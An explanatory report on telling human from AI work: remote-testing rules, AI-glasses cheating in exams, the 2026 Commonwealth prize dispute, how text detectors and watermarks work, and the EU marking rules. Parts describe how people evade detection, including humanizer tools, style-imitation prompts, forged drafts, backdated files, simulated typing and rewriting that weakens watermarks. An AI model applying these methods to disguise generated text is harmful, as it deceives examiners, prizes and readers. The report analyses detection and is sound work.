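LSAC studied how far candidates would have to travel. Its head of LSAT operations said in the podcast *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) that 93% of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within one hour of a test centre, and 99.7% within three hours.

Only the last group can ask for an exemption because of distance. LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* lists four groups who may test remotely:

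- people with certain disability-related accommodations
- members of the American military on active duty abroad, and family members stationed with them
- people taking a domestic test who are more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with available capacity
- people whose domestic centre closes unexpectedly and whom LSAC cannot easily move to another

"Domestic" covers the United States, its territories and Canada. Candidates in other countries get no exemption for distance, even if they live 500 miles from the nearest centre. The rule applies only to the multiple-choice portion of the LSAT.

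The number of seats matters as much as the distance to a test centre. LSAC aimed to provide more than 32,000 seats for August 2026, about 20% more than the number of test takers a year earlier. Registrations rose by only about 5%, so the total looks ample, although spare seats in one region don't help test takers in another.

PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* reports that ACCA students pointed out that Northern Ireland had one test centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. That student cannot test at home under ACCA's country-based rule, because the United Kingdom has centres. The student would not qualify under LSAC's rule either, since 140 miles each way falls short of its distance limit.

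ACCA says it will provide additional support for disabled candidates inside its centres, although Kingsley Napley, a law firm, describes medical needs as grounds for a remote exam. LSAC instead decides case by case which approved accommodations work better at home. A candidate who needs a human reader, for example, would disturb others in a test centre because both have to speak aloud. LSAC's centres offer common screen-reading, magnification and voice-recognition programs. Candidates who rely on other software must ask LSAC to check that it is compatible and secure.

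An exemption can also disadvantage the people who receive it. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, says that everyone still testing remotely will face "heightened security measures" and a live human supervisor. When 40% of candidates tested at home, nobody could infer anything about a person from that choice. Now the remote group is small and includes many people with disabilities, so any false alarms will disproportionately affect them. But LSAC can watch a few hundred people much more carefully than it could watch 10,000.

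Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility* objects that security and access need not conflict, since remote testing suggested that a system could provide both. That may have been true in 2020, but it is harder to believe about an exam for which businesses were selling near-perfect scores. The objection still has force for the 670 in every 10,000 who gain nothing from the distance exemption.

### AI glasses

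A supervised exam is strong evidence that a candidate worked without AI only if the supervisor can recognise an AI device. AI-enabled glasses are now cheap and increasingly look like ordinary ones, and many candidates need glasses to read the exam paper. Cases from 2026 show exam authorities trying to adapt.

*As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (Jung, 2026) reports that supervisors in South Korea caught three people wearing AI glasses in engineering certification exams in May, and also caught two people in an English test that employers use in hiring. The education ministry later told local education offices to classify AI glasses as prohibited items in exam rooms and to watch for suspicious behaviour. The national university entrance exam already banned all electronic devices, so for that exam the order mostly made an existing ban explicit.

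Universities have moved more slowly. Seoul National University told Jung that it had not yet discussed the matter, and three other leading universities had no specific guidelines. Chung-Ang University's medical college banned the glasses in September 2025, but Jung notes that its advice to supervisors may already be out of date because the newest models are slimmer.

Liu reports in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* that Chinese authorities required all glasses to be screened at the June 2026 college entrance exam, which more than 10 million people take. Universities there run their own exams with less security. The OECD incident summary *AI Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Exams* (2026) reports that South China Agricultural University invalidated the results of several students who had used AI glasses in finals, and that it then introduced stricter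 checks and AI monitoring.

The OECD's *AI Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Taiwan University Entrance Exam* (2026) describes a candidate who wore AI glasses to an entrance exam for medicine and dentistry. Supervisors noticed the candidate staring oddly at the paper, and an inspection found that the frame was warm. The candidate received a zero, and the university began reviewing its rules.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, acted more because of a warning than a scandal. Phones and other devices were already the most common form of student malpractice in England, with 2,225 cases in 2025, or 44.3% of the total (The News International, *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns*, 2026). In June 2026 Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, said that Ofqual must "move really fast" on wearable technology, though he expected a ban on phones in schools to make exam rules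 easier to enforce (Kenney, *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*, 2026). On 18 November Ofqual wrote to the exam boards about wearable technology and AI in coursework. The boards must now train invigilators to deal with wearable devices before the summer 2027 exams (Tes, *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech*, 2026).

Nobody knows how many people cheat without being caught. Thomas Corbin, who researches assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that most known cases were "just happenstance", found because someone saw something odd or reported a classmate. If so, the handful of known cases in each country is a poor guide to the total.

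Corbin concludes that policing exam rooms will not be worth the money or the social harm of deciding what people may wear. That harm is serious, because stricter checks fall on people who need glasses or hearing aids, and an inspector who can't tell ordinary glasses from AI glasses will either let both through or delay honest candidates. But Corbin goes too far in suggesting that exams can no longer be reliable. Chess arbiters can search players for devices, and an exam body could inspect glasses before the start, as China now does for millions of people. Inspection will not catch everything, but it makes cheating riskier than it is in an exam taken at home.

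### Questioning the candidate

An oral examination avoids some of these problems by testing the person directly. An examiner can ask why a candidate chose one accounting treatment over another, then change a fact and ask what would follow. Someone who has only copied an answer will usually struggle with the second question, because the copied text does not answer it.

A good performance shows that the candidate understands the work at the time of the interview, but not who produced it, since a candidate can study an AI's report beforehand. This may be acceptable for a professional qualification, because the public mainly needs to know that an accountant understands accounts. It is a serious gap for a coursework grade that is supposed to reward the student's own writing. The interview also has to take place in person, or the exam body must again rely on a webcam to detect hidden help.

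Cost is the obvious obstacle. If two examiners, each paid £45 an hour, questioned every candidate for 20 minutes, their pay would come to £30 per exam, before any spending on rooms, preparation or appeals. For the 136,544 exams in ACCA's June session, that would total about £4.1 million. Recruiting enough examiners might be harder than paying them. The interviews would take about 91,000 examiner hours, so finishing within two weeks would require some 1,300 people working full time.

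Questioning a random sample is much cheaper. If ACCA interviewed 5% of candidates after each exam, it would spend about £205,000, and someone who cheated in ten exams would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of facing at least one interview. Whether that deters people depends on the penalty. ACCA can remove students from its register, which would prevent them from starting an accountancy career.

Interviews are also less consistent than written papers, because examiners differ in severity and a 20-minute interview covers only a small part of a syllabus. Statisticians measure consistency with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect agreement. If a single examiner's marks have a reliability of *r*, the average of marks from *k* independent examiners has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.6, using two examiners raises the reliability to 0.75,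 and using four raises it to 0.86. The gain is smaller when two examiners sit in the same interview, because they hear the same answers to the same few questions.

When an interview is used as evidence of cheating, the base rate matters as much as it does for a text detector. If 10% of candidates had AI write their work, 70% of them can't explain it, and 5% of honest candidates freeze or forget, then nearly four in ten of those who fail the interview are innocent. An exam body should therefore treat a bad interview as a reason to look for other evidence, such as drafts.

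Honest candidates would be more likely to fail if they stammer, are very anxious, or are working in a second language, because interviews are harder for them. Some deaf and autistic candidates will need a different format. An interviewer also sees the candidate's face and hears their accent, whereas written scripts can be marked anonymously. Extra time, written questions and a recording for appeals would help, but would make each interview longer and more expensive.

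### Exams without AI, jobs with it

These precautions are all based on the idea that an exam should measure what people can do alone. Accountants increasingly work with AI, and ACCA is adding AI and data science to its qualification as part of the qualification's first overhaul in a decade. After seeing the glasses' results in Hong Kong, Meng asked how much knowledge students still need to memorise, and whether universities should let them use AI in assessments.

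The case for keeping AI out of exams is that qualified people will later have to check its work. An accountant who signs off AI-prepared accounts is useful only if they can notice when the accounts are wrong, and they can't do that by asking the same system whether it made a mistake. Kong Siu Cheung, an education professor in Hong Kong, told Liu that people should use AI but should not "outsource your thinking capability". Passing an exam without AI is reasonable evidence that someone has that capability.

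But unaided exams can reward the wrong skills. A candidate who calculates quickly from memory may be poor at checking a long document drafted by a machine, and checking is likely to be a larger part of the job. Knowledge doesn't guarantee diligence either. Engineer A in the NSPE's ethics opinion was licensed but gave AI-drafted plans only a cursory look, and nothing in that opinion suggests that a harder licensing exam would have changed this.

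Exam bodies could test candidates both with and without AI in the same building. One paper would exclude AI and cover the knowledge an accountant needs to recognise an error. In another, the exam body would give candidates an AI system and a set of AI-drafted accounts containing deliberate mistakes. It could log every request and see whether a candidate checked the figures or just accepted the draft. Candidates would have much less reason to hide AI use in the second paper, although someone might still try to bring in a better model.

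## A short story prize: text detectors and drafts

A short story can take weeks to write, usually at home, so a literary prize can't supervise its entrants the way an exam body can. If organisers suspect that AI wrote a story, they can run the text through a detector or ask the writer for drafts. In the dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a leading detector classified three of the five regional winners' stories as wholly or partly AI-generated, but the organisers cleared all five writers after examining drafts and notes.

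### From publication to the overall prize

The Commonwealth Foundation, an intergovernmental organisation, awards the prize for unpublished short fiction by citizens of Commonwealth countries. Entry is free, and the first readers don't know who wrote the stories. According to the Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), 7,806 people entered that year. The judges chose a winner from each of five regions. Each regional prize was worth £2,500, and one of the five winners would receive £5,000 as overall winner. The British literary magazine *Granta* had published the regional winners since 2012 but had no say in choosing them. It put the 2026 winners' stories on its website in mid-May.

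The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a poor farmer who plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well. Within days, readers were posting lines from it as examples of chatbot prose. Vauhini Vara's Atlantic article on the dispute, *The 'Granta' AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026), quotes one: "Her hair is midnight rain; her laugh is bright as zinc." Readers also ran the story through the detector Pangram, which labelled it entirely AI-generated.

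Suspicion soon spread to two other winners. According to Scroll.in, a research scientist at Pangram said that none of the winning stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written, but that three of the 2026 winners did, at least in part. Pangram rated "The Bastion's Shadow", by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, as 100% AI-written and "Mehendi Nights", by Sharon Aruparayil of India, as 88%. These figures are estimates of how much of each text came from AI, not of the probability that the writer used it.

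People also looked for clues outside the stories. Nazir had posted enthusiastically about AI on LinkedIn, and a blog post praising AI carried Aruparayil's name, though she denied writing it. These posts are about as informative as the green sneakers in Regan's chess example, since plenty of people who praise AI write their own fiction. Vara contacted all three writers, but only Aruparayil replied. She said she had not used AI to write, edit or develop the story and had saved time-stamped drafts, but she declined to share them.

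The Foundation at first relied on the writers' word. On 19 May its director-general, Razmi Farook, announced that every shortlisted writer had said they used no AI and that the Foundation had confirmed this. The next day she told Vara that the Foundation had confirmed it by asking the winners again. A second denial adds very little, because anyone who had hidden AI use once would presumably do so again. Farook explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that the Foundation did not use AI checkers because uploading unpublished fiction raised problems of consent and ownership. She said the prize had to work on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed.

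Rausing (2026), *Granta*'s publisher, disclosed that the magazine had shown Nazir's story to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot, and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude's response was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also identified two passages, about a morning greeting and an acre of land, as the most likely to have a human core. Rausing warned that an AI's critique of the writers might reflect AI bias, and said that *Granta* might never learn the truth.

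Asking a chatbot is a poor test even when its answer is right. The maker of a detector can measure its error rate on thousands of texts of known origin, but *Granta* had no error rate for Claude's opinion of a short story. Chatbots can also write fluent, detailed reasons for a wrong answer. *Granta* could at least have asked the same question about a dozen winning stories from before 2022. Futurism's *It's a Lit Mag World* reports that Rausing's statement further baffled literary people.

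The Foundation then spent a month on a fuller review. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was satisfied that the five regional winners had not used AI to write their stories. Staff had talked in detail with all five about how they worked, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. The Foundation still had not run a detector, although Farook now accepted that detectors can be useful indicators.

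By then *Granta* had decided to stop publishing the winners. Its board ended all external publishing partnerships, citing the magazine's editorial integrity. It made no finding about the stories and acknowledged that the writers strongly rejected the accusations. At the end of June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner. The Foundation stands by the outcome of the review, but it has since postponed the opening of the 2027 competition to January while it reviews its entry rules (Commonwealth Foundation, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

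### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one, usually a fairly likely one. A detector can run someone's text through a language model and look up the probability of each token the writer chose. After "The farmer walked to the", the word "field" might have a probability of 20% and "opera" 0.01%. If nearly all the choices are likely, the text looks machine-made.

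The usual measure is called perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A lower figure means more predictable text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, or how much predictability varies from sentence to sentence. People tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while AI text is often more even.

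Predictability is only an indirect clue to who wrote something. A standard legal clause is predictable because lawyers have used it thousands of times, and people writing in a second language often stick to common words. AI text can also be unpredictable. "Bright as zinc" is an unlikely phrase, which would count in favour of a human writer, but readers took odd metaphors like it as signs of a chatbot.

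The other main approach is to train a classifier. Developers collect and label many human-written and AI-written texts, then adjust a neural network until it can tell the two groups apart. The groups have to be comparable. If all the human texts were novels and all the AI texts were business emails, the network could succeed by learning to tell novels from emails. Developers can avoid this by having a language model write a
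 story of similar length on the same subject for each human story, which leaves differences mostly in wording and structure.

Developers can then search a large collection of human writing for texts that the classifier wrongly flags, and retrain it with those included. Pangram credits this method, called hard-negative mining, for its low false positive rate. A classifier may pick up patterns that nobody has named, which makes individual verdicts hard to explain. A chess player can dispute the move probabilities in Regan's model, but a writer whose story a neural network has flagged has nothing comparable to dispute.

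Neither approach requires a watermark or any help from the company whose model may have written the text.

### How often detectors are wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one. They used nearly 2,000 human passages of six kinds, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and AI passages from four language models. Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. This held for passages of 50 words or fewer, and for AI text rewritten by a "humanizer", a program designed to get text past detectors.

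Jabarian and Imas also suggested a sensible way to choose a detector. An institution first sets the highest false positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then compares how much AI text each detector misses under that cap. With a strict cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met it without losing accuracy.

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from more recent language models. The human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 established authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All dated from before 2022, so no chatbot could have written them.

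Epoch then had three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write two passages for each author. For one passage, the model read five samples of the author's work and imitated the style on a subject of its choice. For the other, the model received only a basic request for a piece on the same topic, such as a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 passages of each type.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
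|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Human fiction wrongly flagged | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 (10%) |
| Plainly prompted AI text missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed, all genres | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1 of 99 (1%) | 2 of 99 (2%) | 5 of 99 (5%) |
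| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

Someone who asks a chatbot for a story and submits the result is therefore very likely to be caught if anyone runs a detector. Giving the model samples of an author's prose makes detection harder, particularly in scientific writing, where conventions may leave fewer differences for a detector to find. The samples made little difference in fiction. However, Epoch did not test paraphrasing software or manual editing, and a determined cheat could combine several methods.

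Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with any true error rate up to roughly 0.6%. If a detector wrongly flagged a share *p* of human passages, the chance of seeing no errors in 495 independent passages would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. For fiction alone, with 165 passages, the limit is about 1.8%.

Even these limits may be too low, because the passages were not fully independent. Epoch took five from each author, and a detector that misclassifies one of an author's passages may well misclassify others. In the extreme case, where a detector always classified an author's five passages the same way, Epoch would effectively have had 99 observations instead of 495, and the limit would be about 3%. Established authors' old work is also easy to find online, so a detector's developers could have trained it on some of the same passages. It would probably do better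 on those than on a new story.

If every writer were honest, a false positive rate of 0.6% would lead the Foundation to wrongly flag about 47 writers if it screened all 7,806 entries. If it screened only the shortlist of 25, it would have a 14% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. As with student essays, the share of flags that were wrong would also depend on how common AI use was among the entries.

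### Bias against non-native writers

Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. They made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

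The likely reason was that the TOEFL essays used a narrower range of words, which made them more predictable, and most of the detectors relied on predictability. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate dropped to about 12%.

This finding is weak evidence about Pangram, which does not use perplexity and was not available at the time. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English writing. The older result still influences the debate. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) calls detectors unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English speakers, and links to Stanford's summary of the 2023 research as support. That was a fair criticism of the detectors schools used in 2023, but applying it to the verdicts on the prize stories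 requires new evidence.

Tests on language learners do not settle the question for Nazir, though. English is the official language of Trinidad, and a Trinidadian writer may draw on local vocabulary and speech rhythms without being a learner. Epoch's well-known authors are not an ideal comparison either, because many of the prize's finalists are at the start of their careers.

Even an accurate detector can be used unfairly if people check some writers more readily than others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.6% of everyone's stories, and people check 1,000 stories by African and Caribbean writers but only 100 by British writers. On average, six honest African and Caribbean writers would face an accusation, compared with fewer than one British writer. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize for African Writing, told NPR that racism was behind the way people were using the technology.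 Checking the winners of every major prize would be fairer but would lead to more wrong accusations overall.

### Edited, dictated and translated text

Each passage in Epoch's test was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, so every verdict was clearly right or wrong. Pangram and GPTZero can also return a verdict of "mixed", which Epoch counted as a miss when AI had written the whole passage. If Epoch had counted these verdicts as detections, Pangram's miss rate on imitations would have fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%. But much real writing combines human and AI text, and in those cases there may be no correct verdict.

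A language model that changes 150 words of a 3,000-word story might replace one word in each sentence or write the ending. Either way, AI has contributed 5% of the words, but most judges would care far more about the ending. A model might also rephrase almost every sentence of a story whose plot, characters and images came from the writer. A detector would probably flag that story, as Pangram flagged many of the lightly corrected essays in Rajendhran and colleagues' tests.

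Nazir's use of dictation raises a similar difficulty. He told *The Observer* that because of health conditions he writes with speech-to-text software "followed by minimal keyboard editing". RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026) asks whether he dictated into an ordinary word processor or an AI system, and whether AI then cleaned up the text. The distinction matters because traditional dictation software is designed to reproduce what the speaker said, while some newer tools use a language model to remove hesitations and smooth out the phrasing. A writer could sincerely believe that every sentence was their own after software had reworded many of them. The Foundation gave no indication that this had happened to Nazir's story.

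An author may also not know that someone else used AI on the text. The novelist who wrote the horror novel *Shy Girl* told reporters that an editor she had hired for an earlier, self-published version had used AI. Her publisher, Hachette, withdrew the British edition and cancelled the American one. The Commonwealth prize accepts stories in translation. If a translator relied on AI, a detector could be checking machine-written English even though the author wrote all of the original.

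Rules about the writing process can at least specify what people may do. Kate Gilgan, who wrote a "Modern Love" column for *The New York Times*, told Vara that she had used at least five AI products for "inspiration and guidance and correction". The *Times* later barred freelancers from using AI in this way. Writers can understand the ban fairly easily, but editors can't enforce it from the text alone.

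### What drafts and typing records prove

Process evidence can show how a story developed. A set of drafts might contain a character the writer later removed, or an ending that changed twice. An online word processor's version history also records when the writer added and deleted text, so an examiner can see whether 2,000 words were added at once. A typing record captures individual keystrokes and pauses. People composing a story usually stop, go back and rewrite, whereas someone copying from another screen tends to type steadily from beginning to end.

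None of these records can show where an idea came from. A writer who reads a plot suggestion on a phone and then develops it at the keyboard leaves much the same record as one who thought of the plot unaided. The records are best at ruling out the crudest cheating, which is pasting in a finished story.

People can also forge drafts. Anyone can ask a language model for three rougher versions of a finished story and some plausible notes. File dates are easy to change, for instance by resetting the computer's clock before saving. A version history on a company's server is much harder to backdate, and so is a draft that the writer emailed to a friend months earlier. But a cheat who expects questions can retype the AI's story over several evenings and add some false starts. Software can also type out a prepared text at human speed, with pauses and corrections.

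Drafts are therefore most convincing when the writer had no reason to expect anyone to ask for them. That was probably true of most entrants in 2026. It will be less true from now on, because everyone who followed the dispute knows what the Foundation looked at.

The Caine Prize investigated a similar accusation later in the year. In October 2026 the prize went to Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, for a story about a father who becomes obsessed with exotic fish. Days later, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram flagged almost the whole story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI. Experts from inside and outside the organisation spent a month interviewing those involved and examining drafts and timestamps. According to NPR, they established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours in total. The prize let the award stand. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe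 Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reports that the review found "no evidence" of generative AI use.

If the timestamps are genuine, twenty-seven hours of work is good evidence that the writer didn't paste in a finished story. It is weaker evidence against smaller kinds of help, because timestamps don't show what else the writer had open. The prize still learned something from them that it could not have learned from Pangram's score.

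Honest writers sometimes leave odd-looking records. Dictated text arrives in bursts that can resemble pasting in a version history. In Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), Nazir describes completing six or seven drafts, often dictating into his phone and refining each line before moving on because he could see only a few lines at a time. A record of that process would show very little typing. Someone who drafts in a notebook and types up a clean copy would produce the same typing record as someone copying from a chatbot.

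Keeping records also takes writers' time and reduces their privacy. If each of the 7,806 entrants spent an extra hour saving and organising drafts, the total would be more than 300 hours for every shortlisted writer, and the organisers would have no reason to look at the records of entrants who weren't shortlisted. Early drafts may include painful family material that the writer cut for good reason, and a typing record preserves even sentences deleted after ten seconds. Aruparayil's refusal to send her drafts to a journalist is understandable and shouldn't count against her.

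Keeping drafts is hardest for writers who share a computer or work on an old phone with little storage, and organisers who want to find less-heard voices should take care not to exclude them. A reasonable compromise is to tell all entrants in advance to keep whatever drafts they normally produce, in any form, and to ask only shortlisted writers to submit them. Organisers shouldn't treat missing drafts as evidence of AI use if the rules didn't require entrants to keep them.

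### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The detector evidence on the Commonwealth stories deserves more weight than many of the writers' defenders gave it. The prize has five regional winners a year, which makes about 65 winning stories from 2012 to 2024, and Pangram reportedly attributed none of them to AI. By the same calculation as before, zero errors in 65 stories is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 4.5%. If errors were independent, a detector with even that rate would flag three or more of five human stories in only about one year in 1,200.

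So the three flags are unlikely to be bad luck, and a shared cause is more plausible. Judges may have favoured a lush, metaphor-heavy style that Pangram associates with AI, and writers who read a lot of AI text may be picking up its style. Dictation and grammar software could also have changed the wording of stories that people otherwise wrote themselves. The older winning stories can't rule out these possibilities, since most date from before chatbots were common, and *Granta* had published them online, where developers could have used them for training.

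The Foundation had evidence that Pangram lacked, because it could question the writers and see how the stories had changed from draft to draft. If the documents are authentic, they are much more direct evidence of who wrote the stories than a score based on the final wording. But outsiders have to take this largely on trust, because Farook's statement lists the types of evidence without describing what the drafts contained or how anyone checked that they were genuine. Both organisations also had an interest in the outcome. The Foundation was reviewing its own prize, in consultation with the judges who had chosen the winners, while Pangram sells the detector and its own researcher publicised the results.

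It is hard to see why the Foundation didn't run a detector as part of its review. Its concern about uploading unpublished fiction was reasonable for the thousands of stories that nobody outside the competition had read. But the five winning stories were already on *Granta*'s website, where strangers had found them and put them through Pangram, and the Foundation could have asked the five writers for permission. Farook also objected that detectors give inconsistent results. Epoch's test gives this some support, since Originality.ai flagged a tenth of human fiction and the other two detectors flagged none, but that is a reason to choose the detector carefully.

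A detector could even have helped the writers. If a writer published work before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, organisers can run several of those pieces through the same detector. Any flags would show that the writer's natural style triggers false positives, which would greatly weaken the case against the new story. A lack of flags would prove much less, because people's writing changes, but the test takes little effort and uses work that is already public.

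Unlike sports tribunals, prizes have no agreed standard of proof. In September 2026 the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, the leading French literary award, investigated a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist, although he denied using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize kept their winners, who also denied using AI. The difference may come partly from the evidence and partly from how sure each organisation thought it had to be.

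Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe Pangram's score and that a shadow will always hang over his work. A prize can't do much to persuade people who have made up their minds, but it could give everyone else more information. It could name the independent specialists who examined the files, explain whether the timestamps came from the writer's computer or a company's server, and describe in general terms what the drafts showed, without publishing anyone's private notes.

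## European marking rules: watermarks in AI text

Pangram judged the Commonwealth prize stories by their style, because nothing in the text recorded where it came from. A watermark is a statistical signal that the AI provider's software leaves in the wording as the model generates text. Anyone with the right key can test for it later without judging the style. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required providers to mark the text their systems generate, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now do so for at least some users.

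### Counting favoured tokens

The easiest watermarking method to understand is one that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a function that splits the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The software then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely, and the model picks as usual. The split changes at every step, so no word is always favoured and readers don't notice the watermark.

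If the favoured tokens have a combined probability of *P*, and the software multiplies their weight by *w*, their new probability is *wP* / (*wP* + 1 − *P*). If *P* is 50% and *w* is 1.86, the new probability is 65%.

A detector with the key repeats the splits and counts how many of the text's tokens were favoured. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. In text without the mark, about half the tokens land in the favoured set by luck. If *G* of *N* tokens are favoured, the z-score is

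*z* = (*G* − *N*/2) / (√*N* / 2)

Suppose a detector finds 130 favoured tokens in a text of 200. Unmarked text would average 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the z-score is 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. If someone rewrites the passage and only 110 favoured tokens remain, the z-score falls to 1.4, which about one unmarked text in 13 would reach.

| Text | Tokens | Favoured | z-score |
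|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| The same text after rewriting | 200 | 110 | 1.4 |
| Short marked text | 60 | 39 | 2.3 |
| Long marked text | 800 | 520 | 8.5 |
| 200 marked tokens mixed with 200 human ones | 400 | 230 | 3.0 |

A watermark detector's false positive rate can be calculated, whereas the maker of a text detector has to estimate it from samples of human writing. The rate also shouldn't depend on the writer's style. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that the finding that text detectors are biased against non-native English writers doesn't carry over directly, because a watermark detector looks for a key rather than predictable prose.

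The arithmetic assumes that each token is independent, like a coin toss. Boilerplate violates this assumption because a phrase that recurs ten times produces the same favoured tokens ten times. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports concern about false positives on repetitive code and configuration files. A well-designed detector would count each repeated phrase only once.

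### How SynthID-Text differs

Favouring half the vocabulary distorts the model's output slightly. Google's SynthID-Text can avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and gives each a value computed from the key and the preceding tokens. It then runs a knockout tournament in which the candidate with the higher value wins each match, and adds the final winner to the text. The detector recomputes each token's value and averages them. The average is unusually high in marked text.

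Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each word a 50% chance and the tournament has one round with two candidates. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the key makes no difference. Otherwise, the word to which the key assigns the higher value wins. The chance of "overcast" therefore rises to 75% if it has the higher value and falls to 25% if "grey" does. These values vary with the preceding words, so over many sentences the model uses "overcast" as often as it would without the watermark.

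More rounds make the signal stronger. Even in this form, the method has a small drawback, because repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike when the key is fixed. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked output across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no difference in users' feedback, though Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody outside the company could check this.

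### Why short or factual text carries little signal

Both methods need the model to have more than one plausible next word. Anthropic's example of a sentence with only one is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is right. If the model gave that word a 99% chance, the first method would raise the combined chance of the alternatives only from 1% to 1.8%, even if all of them were in the favoured set. In a one-round SynthID tournament, the two candidates would differ only 2% of the time.

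Entropy measures how much choice there is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *pᵢ*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and the Newton example has 0.08 bits.

Forced tokens also dilute the signal from the others. If half of a 200-token passage is forced, it would contain about 65 favoured tokens from the free half and 50 from the forced half. That total of 115 gives a z-score of 2.1, half that of an ordinary marked passage of the same length.

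Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of unmarked text. It caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On code it did little better than guessing, scoring a marked program higher than an unmarked one only 55–57% of the time. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

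The watermark did not measurably harm the prose. One model's code passed its tests 3.1 percentage points less often, and the other model's code was unaffected. This experiment suggests that detecting the watermark in code is a bigger problem than the loss of quality many users feared when Anthropic announced its watermark for Claude.

A university could not rely on detection rates this low. If 1,000 of its 10,000 essays were AI-written, all by a marked model and all about 200 tokens long, the detector would correctly flag 390, miss 610 and wrongly flag 90. The commercial text detectors in Epoch AI's tests missed at most 1% of AI passages written from plain prompts, though those passages were longer, at about 500 words. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the values. Google's release also includes a trained detector, and a provider may get better results from its own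 system, but outsiders can't tell because no provider has published the settings it uses.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers marking and labelling. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reprints it alongside more detailed commitments. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that publish certain kinds of AI text to tell readers that AI was involved.

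The marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a provider that fails to mark its output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

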